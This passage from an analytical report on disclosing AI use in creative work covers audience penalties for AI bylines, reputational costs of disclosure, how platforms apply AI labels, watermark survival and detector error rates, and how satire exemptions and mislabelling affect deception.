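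Todasco and Cesare, by contrast, found no reliable penalty. Their stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 across the four ratings with the human byline and 4.52 with the AI one, a difference that could be due to chance. But that gap, about 4%, is not far from the 6.2% average, and an experiment with 254 people could reliably detect only a much larger effect. The two results are compatible if the true penalty is small. The penalty may also have shrunk since 2024, but an experiment this size can't establish that.

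The author line did have a large effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated 148 minutes when it was credited to J. Taylor, 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude, and 75 minutes when they saw no author. Readers who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, even within the group that saw the AI label. People with a favourable view of AI were also much more willing to recommend an "AI" story, so opposite reactions may partly cancel out in the average. The researchers excluded 43 of the 300 original participants from the analysis because they could not correctly recall the author line they had just seen. Casual readers may overlook a byline at least as often.

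Authenticity is the most consistent explanation in Raj and colleagues' data. Whenever they measured how authentic readers found a text, the AI label lowered that rating, and the penalty for the label was no longer significant once they controlled for authenticity. This is a statistical association, and a reader who dislikes a story for another reason may also call it inauthentic.

### Music

Results for music vary more. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 studies of listeners, some of which used the identical-work design:

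| What people heard | Participants | Effect of attributing it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The same classical piano recording, credited to a human pianist or an autonomous AI piano | 120 | Lower liking, quality and engagement |
| Eight AI-generated pop songs with random labels | 64 | No general penalty; higher ratings for positive emotion |
| Human-made classical and electronic music, in five experiments | 136 to 399 each | A clearer penalty for classical music, weak or absent for some electronic music |

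The genre difference makes sense if listeners already associate electronic music with machines but expect a classical pianist to express something. *Moral echoes*, a study of how listeners respond to what they know about a musician, notes that many people's most cherished musical experiences involve a deep feeling of human connection.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played eight short piano pieces to 300 Americans, each labelled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". Human composers had written four of the pieces and software the other four. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI, and they rated the stories as slightly less engaging under the AI label (3.23 against 3.42 on a six-point scale). Whether a human or software had actually written the piece made no clear difference. The label's effect was small,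 but it influenced whether listeners imagined a story as well as how they rated it.

### How much worse than saying nothing?

Two experiments included a group that saw no label, so they allow a comparison of labelled and unlabelled work, which is the one relevant to a disclosure law. One is the experiment with J. Taylor. The other, *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), compared music that people believed was AI-generated, music they believed came from soundtracks, and music with no information about its source.

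| Average rating | Human-sounding source | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for music | 3.15 | 2.89 | 2.87 |
| Short fiction, out of 7 | 4.72 | 4.37 | 4.52 |

In the music experiment, the AI label did practically no harm compared with no label, and the whole gap came from a bonus for the soundtrack label. In the fiction experiment, the story with no named author did worst, though none of the differences was reliable. So the 6.2% figure may overstate what artists would lose if a law made them label work that would otherwise have no label. Two modest experiments are not enough to be sure, and a novel in a shop, unlike the nameless story in the survey, has a person's name on the cover. An AI label would take away that novel's human bonus, so the 6.2% figure is the right one in that case.

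### What makes the penalty smaller

Disclosing AI use after people have experienced a work softens their reaction a little but does not remove the penalty. In one set of experiments in He and Sun's review, people who said they would resist AI music became less resistant once they had heard it, although some remained reluctant to endorse or support it. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated an image, learned that AI had made it, and then rated it lower. European film-makers who put their notice in the closing credits could therefore expect a milder reaction, but some viewers would still think less of the film.

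Evidence of human effort might also help. Wang, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people rated AI art higher when they saw human effort in it, and a review which found that gallery settings reduced the bias against it. But when Raj and colleagues told readers that a person had used AI as a tool, it did not help. Perhaps merely mentioning a person is too vague to change what people imagine, and they need to know what the person did.

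Real funding decisions on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter offer some support for this. Since August 2023 the site has required creators to explain how their projects use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared how funding changed for AI projects and for other projects after the rule began. Funds raised by AI projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and the number of backers by 23.9%. Projects that used more AI lost more. Specific and sincere-sounding explanations reduced the losses, and very upbeat ones increased them. In follow-up experiments, specific explanations made creators seem more competent and made people less worried that the creators were making misleading claims about AI.

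The 39.8% fall is far larger than any drop in ratings, but it does not come from comparing responses to the same work with and without disclosure. Different projects appeared before and after the rule. If public hostility to AI grew after August 2023, it would have hurt AI projects but not the others, and the resulting fall would look like an effect of the rule. Backers were also paying for things that did not exist yet, so they had little to judge except the creator, whereas someone who has just read a story can judge the story itself.

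*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that detailed explanations of AI use reduced trust and one-line notices did not, although participants said they preferred detail. Readers may take a long explanation as a sign of a problem. Audiences might respond better to detailed explanations from novelists and painters, because an account of how a work was made is often part of its appeal, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

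### Why honest makers are tempted to keep quiet

Disclosure lowers people's opinion of the maker as well as the work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how much people trust someone who discloses using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, including students, hiring managers and legal analysts. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

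Gentler wording did not prevent the loss of trust, even when people said AI had only proofread their work or a human had checked the output. People with a positive attitude to technology reacted less strongly, but regular users of AI did not. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article by the two researchers, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, because people expect human effort in tasks like writing and design, and someone who admits to using AI seems to have broken a rule about how the work should be done.

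Designers fared worst when they hid their use of AI and somebody else revealed it. But they still have an incentive to hide it if exposure is unlikely. If disclosure lowers trust in a designer by *d*, exposure lowers it by a larger amount *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, a designer who thinks only of reputation will hide the AI whenever *p* × *e* is smaller than *d*. For example, if disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure by 30, that designer will hide it as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds. For most short stories and illustrations, the chance is probably far below that.

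A legal duty can change this calculation by adding a fine or making exposure more likely, but it does not lower *d*, because people penalise mandatory disclosure too. Schilke and Reimann argue in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that the threat of exposure can make people comply if an organisation enforces its policy strictly, for instance with AI-detection software. The next section covers how well that works.

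The temptation not to disclose is strongest for people who used only a little AI, because a bare label doesn't show how much they did themselves. One Instagram creator in *Unspectacular Feed* had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed this, and worried that a label would make viewers assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another described the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. The researchers propose a system of credits that lists where, how and why somebody used AI. They tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers, and creators said it helped them explain their decisions precisely. Some makers would resist disclosing that much, since one regarded the prompts behind an image as private creative work.

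Non-disclosure already seems to be normal in self-published fiction. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used detection software on the full text of novels sold on Amazon and found that 20% contained substantial AI text. According to Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, none of those books disclosed it. They earned 12.1% of sales, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and earned 71.7%. Disclosure cannot have caused that shortfall, because buyers received none. Weaker writing, less marketing or less experienced authors could explain it.

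Some readers suspect AI use even when nobody discloses it. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling non-fiction books on Amazon and found that 4.4% accused the author of using AI. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but it was also 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for bland prose, which people also write without AI. The prize-winning stories show how such a suspicion could harm an innocent author. Readers would have less reason to suspect unlabelled books if they could rely on AI-written ones being labelled, but that would require most AI users to comply.

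Publishers have started to act on suspicion too. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations that AI had generated about 78% of it. *StoryScope* (2026) calls it the first commercially published novel that a publisher cancelled for this reason.

### Prejudice or preference?

Critics of labelling can call it prejudice when readers rate a story lower than they would have under another name. On this view, a law that forces artists to reveal AI use penalises them for being honest. Supporters of labels see the same result as proof that buyers care who made a work, and argue that a seller who leaves this out deprives people of information they would have used.

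The critics are right that readers are being unfair when they call the same words less creative or original because of the byline, since that is a claim about the text and the text has not changed. In the picture test, some people who disliked AI art then fell in love with an AI-made picture, which suggests that the dislike is often not about anything visible. Learning about AI's abilities or using it regularly did not make people fairer either, though it might have if the penalty came from ignorance.

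But people can care how something was made without misjudging its quality. A shopper may prefer a hand-knotted rug to an identical machine-made one, and it would be odd to call that prejudice. A reader may likewise think the prose is fine but prefer to pay a person. Listeners who imagine fewer stories behind "AI" music have lost something they wanted from it, the sense that somebody was trying to express something. Others object to AI art because it may displace artists or because developers trained the models on work without consent. Wang, Cao and colleagues accept that a lower rating may reflect such values rather than confusion.

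If the supporters are right, buyers should also act on the information, and the evidence for that is mixed. Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated, and asked how much money or work they would give to finish it. People rated the "AI" story lower but spent as long reading it and offered as much for it, and this was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Raj and colleagues gave readers the chance to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece of writing, and the label had no clear effect on who accepted.

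Kickstarter's backers did withhold money, so disclosure can affect purchases. But they were risking larger sums on unfinished work, and whether they got anything depended partly on the creator's competence. People spending a few cents on a story they have already started have much less reason to care. Book buyers probably fall in between, since they pay before reading the book but usually after looking at its cover, a sample and some reviews.

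This evidence gives buyers a reasonable but not overwhelming claim to the information. Many say they want it, some would use it, and it is easy to provide. The penalty does not defeat that claim, because an artist who would lose sales by telling the truth was making them partly because buyers believed something false. But the critics are right to object to a crude label. If buyers penalise a writer who used AI for an outline as heavily as one who used it for the whole book, a single word on the cover can mislead them about how the book was made. The buyers' claim therefore favours wording that separates AI-written from AI-assisted work, with room for a sentence about what the person did.

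This argument is also much stronger for a novel sold under a human author's name than for the umbrella clip, because nobody buys the clip. If a label lowered strangers' opinion of the comedian's craft, that would only be a side effect.

### What shops and platforms ask for

Companies that sell creative work have written most of the rules that apply to fiction, games and music, and these rules are largely about authorship:

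| Service | Who declares AI use | What the audience sees |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, since August 2023 | Creators must | An explanation from the creator |
| Amazon's self-publishing service, since September 2023 | Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations, but not about AI assistance | Nothing, when the rule began |
| Steam, a PC games shop, since January 2024 | Developers must | A description on the game's page |
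| Deezer, a music service, since June 2025 | Nobody; Deezer uses its own detection software | A tag on albums with AI-generated tracks |
| Spotify, under a plan announced in September 2025 | Artists and labels, if they choose | A note in the song's credits |

Amazon's rule shows how little a disclosure duty can do for readers, since it requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated content but doesn't require the company to tell buyers. Dibia describes disclosure on book platforms as voluntary, which is fair from the reader's point of view, because each author decides whether to tell readers.

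The stated aims differ too. Valve, which owns Steam, said that the descriptions would help customers understand how a game uses AI, so their main purpose for players is consumer choice. Valve also asks developers to promise that AI content is not illegal or infringing. Spotify presented its credits as a way to build trust and said that it would not demote songs for disclosing AI. Deezer wanted to inform listeners, but it was also concerned about fraud. It reported in 2025 that up to 70% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, meaning that people used bots to play them and collect royalties. The victims of this fraud are other musicians, who share the same pool of money. None of these rules depends on whether audiences could mistake an invented event for a real one.

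Listeners can easily miss a disclosure even when it is available. The Velvet Sundown, a band on Spotify, reached more than a million monthly listeners there in 2025. Wu and Holmes note that anyone who clicked on the album cover could learn that the band was a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", and that AI had produced the songs and artwork. People who let a playlist run would have had no reason to click. Whether that wronged them depends on whether they cared how the music was made, and those who wanted background music for a drive may not have.

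Some writers would rather label human work. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" certificate and logo for books written by a person, allowing minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. The certificate appeals to the same preference for human work as a disclosure duty, but nobody has to admit using AI. The bonus for the soundtrack label suggests that it could also raise readers' opinion of a book. But the certificate depends on authors telling the truth, and they have a commercial reason not to. One false line above the J. Taylor story led readers to credit it with about two and a half hours of human work. Human authors who do not apply could also be suspected of using AI, particularly if the logo becomes common.

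## Labelling at scale: compliance, errors and loopholes

Disclosure duties, like the certificate for human-written books, depend on honesty unless someone can check. Software could do some of the checking if AI tools mark their files and platforms read the marks and show viewers a label. Auditors have tested each of these steps since 2025.

### From the AI tool to the viewer

Labelling at scale depends first on the generating tool adding a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the AI Act's marking duty applied, and found that 38% marked their output adequately and only 8% put a visible label on deepfakes. The major tools have since improved. In a September 2026 test described in *Drowning in AI Slop*, 15 of 17 images and videos made with ten popular tools carried machine-readable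 signals.

The mark then has to survive the upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted one AI-made clip on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the signed metadata that identified it as AI-made. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which did not mention AI and appeared in a description they had to click to open. In the September 2026 test, platforms still removed most marks, although those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can read generally survived. People can also remove marks on purpose, or choose a tool that adds none.

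This loss matters most when a clip moves between platforms, as the umbrella clip might. The European Commission's election guidelines recommend that a label stay on content when others share it, but *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* notes that this covers sharing on the same platform. In the September test, only TikTok consistently added its own mark, which other platforms could read, to the files it labelled.

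The platform then has to look for the mark. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in October 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% (15 of 105).

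Part of the trouble was that companies marked AI-generated images in different ways. Meta's tool used ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used two versions of a signed format. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram seemed to read only the photo metadata and LinkedIn only the signed format. Pinterest looked for both but could not read Google's version. Platforms could fix this with existing technology.

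Some of them may have done so. In September 2026, four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), and Instagram went from one of the worst to the best. The two tests used different files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A label also helps only if people see it, and Instagram and YouTube put some labels in a description that viewers have to open:

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible without a click | Rough chance that a viewer sees a label |
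|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% | 49% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% | 41% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% | 51% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is approximate, because the researchers measured visibility on a separate, much larger set of posts. Even so, when somebody posts an AI clip exactly as the tool made it, viewers have about an even chance of seeing a label. Many providers still had until December to start marking their output, so later results may be better.

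Suspicious viewers could check a file themselves, but the tools are patchy. California's law requires large AI providers to offer a public detector, and companies that signed the providers' section of the EU's Code have promised one. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked at 13 providers and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the available detectors recognised every test image from its own company's tool. Detectors also tend to recognise only one company's content. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) points out that a detected watermark is very strong evidence of AI, but not finding one may only mean that somebody used a different tool.

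Music services have similar gaps. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reports that songs by Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, two well-known AI artists, had no AI label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. Deezer had announced automatic tags more than a year earlier.

### How often makers disclose

Until recently, nearly all labels came from the people who posted. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, collected AI videos on TikTok twice in June 2025. Labels appeared on 42% of the videos in the first collection and 59% in the second, and creators had added all but one of them. Creators labelled 53% of videos made entirely with AI, but only 17% of those that mixed AI with ordinary footage. A comedian's video that inserts an AI-generated mayor into real footage of city hall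 would belong to the second group.

Accounts dedicated to AI content do no better. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* describes 354 TikTok accounts that published over 43,000 posts, almost all of them AI-made, and left about half of their AI content unlabelled. By August 2026 platforms were adding a much larger share of the labels themselves, and creators had added only about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok.

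Advertisers have lawyers and, in some places, a clear legal duty to disclose, but they seem to disclose less than hobbyists. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which did the study, sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding a problem. Its software flagged one file in 11, which implies about 37,000 files. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary files, only about 340 of the 3,379 would be errors. The law did not require a label on every flagged file, but 70% of the flagged files were meant to look real.

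The most important labelling rate for preventing deception is the one for misleading posts. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in four countries during October 2025. Professional fact-checkers found false or misleading posts and noted which contained AI-made images or video. Only 16.5% of the posts with AI-made images or video had a visible label from the platform or the creator, and most of the labels were on TikTok.

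*Drowning in AI Slop* gives a higher figure for August 2026. A search for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" found 43 deepfakes among 400 posts, and 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20% to 47%. The two figures also measure different things, because a deepfake need not make a false claim and the fact-checkers left out satire. Together they suggest that between a sixth and a third of the AI posts that matter most have a label.

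### A thousand AI items

An example with illustrative numbers makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose a feed contains 10,000 authentic items and 1,000 realistic AI items. Of the AI items, 800 are creative works, such as satire and film scenes, and 200 are meant to deceive. Suppose also that 90% of creative makers obey a labelling rule, but only 5% of deceivers do. A platform that uses detection finds 60% of the AI items and wrongly marks 1% of the authentic ones.

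| Design | Creative items marked | Deceptive items marked | Deceptive items unmarked | Authentic items wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers label everything | 720 | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Creative work is exempt | 0 | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Creative work gets lighter disclosure | 720, less prominently | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| The platform detects and labels | 480 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

Exempting creative work removes 720 labels but still leaves 190 deceptive items unmarked, because their makers would not have complied anyway. Any rule that relies on makers to label their own content will have this limit. The platform identifies 12 times as many deceptive items as makers label themselves, since it doesn't need the deceiver's cooperation.

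The table treats every creative item as harmless, but the umbrella clip shows that some can mislead. Suppose that one creative item in ten would fool strangers if someone reposted it, though no study has measured this share for AI satire. Full labelling would mark 72 of these 80 items, while an exemption would mark none. Including the 190 unlabelled deceptive items, full labelling would leave 198 misleading items without a notice and an exemption would leave 270. If half the labels on the creative items disappear in reposting, the 198 rises to 234. Full labelling therefore reduces deception, mainly by marking jokes that spread beyond their intended audience, and it works much better if the label is in the picture.

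Replacing the assumed rates with measured ones changes the picture considerably:

| Source of the rates | Creative items marked | Deceptive items marked | Authentic items wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of creative makers label, as on TikTok in 2025; 16.5% of deceptive items have a label | 400 | 33 | Not measured |
| Labels on deepfakes about risky topics, August 2026 | Not measured | 65 | Not measured |
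| An AI model that judges images by eye, cautious (GPT-5-mini) | 440 | 110 | 1,506 |
| An AI model that judges images by eye, eager (Gemma 3) | 562 | 140 | 3,100 |

The last two rows come from *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from posts on X. The systems found 41% to 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% to 31% of the authentic ones. They also got worse as image generators improved. Gemma 3 found 82% of AI images from early 2023 but only 62% of those from late 2025.

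Better detectors than these exist, and the authentic images were hard cases because people had already shared them with misleading captions. The results still show that one system may not achieve both the 60% rate and the 1% error rate in the example. A platform that reads marks can reach about 60% with very few errors, but only if nobody has tampered with the files, which deceivers have every reason to do. Judging images by their appearance can catch unmarked fakes, but the platform will then wrongly label many real pictures.

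Text is a different problem because written fiction usually reaches readers without any mark. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial text detectors in June 2026 on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. According to The Decoder, the detectors were almost flawless on plain AI text but missed up to one text in five when a model imitated a particular author's style. Epoch AI tried only one way of disguising AI text, so a determined writer might evade detection more often. A bookshop could use such software to find most undisguised AI novels, but it would be less likely to catch a novelist who had a model imitate their own style.

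### Would deceivers hide behind an exemption?

Opponents of an exemption worry that anyone who posts a fake could call it satire. In the example, this loophole would do little harm as long as labelling depends on makers. At most, it would let the 10 deceivers who would have labelled their work (33 at the measured rate) claim to be joking instead, since the others ignore the rule either way.

The exemption does much more harm if it also binds the platform. Suppose a platform finds 120 deceptive items but must remove the label from any item whose poster claims satire. If posters claim satire for half of the items, 60 labels disappear. If they claim it for all of them, detection achieves nothing. The size of the loophole therefore depends on who gets the exemption. Lawmakers can excuse a comedian from adding a notice with little harm to viewers, but they should not let a claim of satire remove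 a label that the platform would otherwise show.

An exemption also makes enforcement harder. If the rule covers everything, a regulator that catches one of the 190 deceivers only has to show that the item was a realistic AI fake. With an exemption, it also has to show that the item was not satire. Lighter disclosure reduces this problem, because a person who falsely claims satire still has to give viewers a notice.

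### Would a universal label become noise?

As in the earlier example of a feed with 400 labelled posts, labels on harmless work weaken the warning, and the effect is stronger here. If makers label everything, only 10 of the 730 labelled items are deceptive, or one in 73. Including the creative items that could fool strangers raises the count to 82, or about one in nine.

Kapwing, a video-editing company, classed nearly 60% of the videos TikTok recommended to new accounts as low-effort AI content, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The figure for YouTube's short videos was about 21%. If all such videos were labelled, new TikTok users would see a label on more than half of their recommended videos and would probably stop reading the labels.

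Evidence of this fatigue is thin. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication about online video, quotes a 2025 study in which labels did not significantly change how users engaged with content, and the TikTok audit from June 2025 found no significant difference either. But people can enjoy a video while knowing that AI made it, so steady engagement doesn't mean they ignored the label. Fatigue would mean that labels affect belief less as they become more common, and neither study measured that.

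Instagram, TikTok and YouTube already avoid some unnecessary labels without deciding what is satire, because they require creators to label only realistic content. A realistic generated mayor needs a label, for example, but a dragon does not. This test is not always clear, but it is easier to apply than a test of genre. Instagram's rule leaves out still images, which is hard to justify because realistic stills can mislead people too.

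### Who carries the burden

When labelling depends on makers, the honest ones bear nearly all of the burden. In the example, 720 of the 730 labels are on creative work, and the 80 creative makers who don't label their work gain an advantage over those who do. At the rate measured on TikTok, 400 wouldn't label their work, so anyone who labelled a story or song would bear the disclosure penalty while half the competition avoided it.

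Platform detection spreads the burden more fairly, because it also labels 48 of those 80 silent makers. It also makes hiding AI use less attractive. In the earlier example, hiding it benefited the designer as long as the chance of exposure was below two thirds. Detection at 60% falls just short of that, so some designers would still take the risk, though adding a small fine would probably be enough to deter them. Artists who accept that they have to disclose therefore have a good reason to want platforms to check everyone else.

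Platforms would have to pay for this, and the pressure could make them overreact. EU law requires them to report their moderation decisions to a public database. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that 9.31% of the decisions Instagram reported from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that 99.97% of those removed the content or made it less visible. The database has no filter for labels, so it doesn't show how many Instagram added. But a satirist would much rather have an unwanted label than lose the post, and a duty on platforms should make labelling the normal response to a realistic fake that breaks no other rule.

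### Labels about harm instead of AI

An AI-origin label cannot help with most misleading images and videos, because AI did not make them. Chrysidis and colleagues classified about 66,000 image posts and 86,000 video posts that X users had flagged as misleading. AI had generated only 16% of the images and 13% of the videos. The largest group, 60% of the images and 76% of the videos, was real material with a false caption. A harm label could cover all of these posts, as well as the impressionist's version of the umbrella speech.

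Harm labels are slow, though. X displays a Community Note only after enough users with different views agree on it. The median AI-made video waited 11.3 hours for its first note, and only 36% of the AI-made videos with notes had one that reached agreement. In the example, that would label at most 72 of the 200 deceptive items, and many people would already have seen them by then. AI images were over-represented by a factor of about 1.6 among the most popular 1% of posts in the collection. Research that Chrysidis and colleagues cite found no significant fall in engagement after X introduced notes to everyone, probably because the notes came too late.

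Someone also has to decide whether a false post is a joke. Science Feedback's fact-checkers put humorous and satirical posts in a separate category and left them out of their misinformation figures. Trained people can therefore tell jokes from misinformation, but it took fact-checkers in four countries to check a sample of 12,000 posts out of 3.3 million. Experts also disagree when they classify posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* applied the European Commission's definition of a deepfake to social media posts, and its researchers reached only moderate agreement on some of the criteria before discussing their differences, even though those criteria don't cover whether a post is funny.

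The designs put the decision about satire in different hands:

| Design | Who decides whether a work is satire | If the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Makers label everything | Nobody | Does not arise, but satire carries the same label as a hoax |
| Creative work is exempt | The maker, then a regulator or court | A convincing fake has no notice |
| Lighter disclosure | The maker, then a regulator or court | A convincing fake has a notice that is too discreet |
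| The platform detects and labels | Nobody, unless the platform grants exemptions | A hoaxer gets the label removed |
| Harm labels | Fact-checkers or ordinary users | A joke carries a "False" label, or a hoax passes as a joke |

Fact-checkers are the best judges on this list because they look at the post in context and have no stake in it, but they are also the scarcest. It makes sense to save them for posts that are spreading fast and use automatic AI-origin labels for the rest, since those labels require no judgement about humour.

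### Real footage with a false label

Most feeds contain far more real material than AI material, so even a low error rate can put many labels on authentic items. In the worked example, the platform catches 120 fakes and wrongly marks 100 of the 10,000 authentic items, an error rate of 1%. With 100,000 authentic items, the same rate would wrongly mark 1,000, more than the 600 AI items the platform marked correctly. With GPT-5-mini's measured error rate and the original 10,000 authentic items, 73% of all labels would be on authentic pictures.

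Errors can do lasting damage during a crisis. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes a picture of a charred body that circulated at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. Some observers dismissed it as AI-made. Several experts said it was probably real, but by then the doubts had spread. In the article's own tests, detectors did better on real images than on fakes, and did well on real videos such as iPhone recordings. Error rates therefore vary widely with the tool and the material, which is a reason for platforms to publish their own error rates.

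Creators often have no way to contest a wrong label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, which covered the rules of 40 platforms in 2025, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for human-made content mislabelled as AI. YouTube has since introduced its own detection system. Creators can remove the labels it adds, but not those based on more reliable signals such as marks. Letting creators remove uncertain labels is sensible when they are honest, but it also lets deceptive creators remove correct ones. A better rule would send disputed labels on widely viewed posts to a human reviewer.

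Wrong labels also help people who want to deny real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, somebody caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. People can also mistake real footage for fake without anyone claiming it is. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI videos circulated that people mistook a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to *Liar's dividend*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

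Experiments suggest that falsely dismissing real evidence as fake is becoming more useful to politicians. Earlier survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans found that the tactic helped when the evidence was a written report, but did little against video. In a newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), people who watched footage of a political scandal rated the politician's leadership more highly if the politician then falsely called the video a deepfake than if the politician apologised. The spread of realistic AI video since the earlier experiments may explain the change, but the studies also differed in design.

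Suppose a mayor announces an umbrella tax, regrets it and claims the genuine recording is AI-made. The absence of an AI label would not prove the recording genuine, because platforms fail to label about four in ten AI uploads even when the marks identifying them are intact. Labelling more of these uploads would make the mayor's claim harder to believe, while exempting satire would make it slightly easier, since a realistic clip without a label could then be AI-made satire.

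A mistaken label on the genuine recording would help the mayor far more, because the platform would seem to confirm the lie. Viewers could judge labels better if they knew what each one was based on. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube can already show the source of some labels, such as a mark from a particular company's tool, which is strong evidence that the tool made or altered the clip. A label based only on software's analysis of the pixels should be worded as a suspicion, and a journalist with the original recording should be able to get the label removed quickly.
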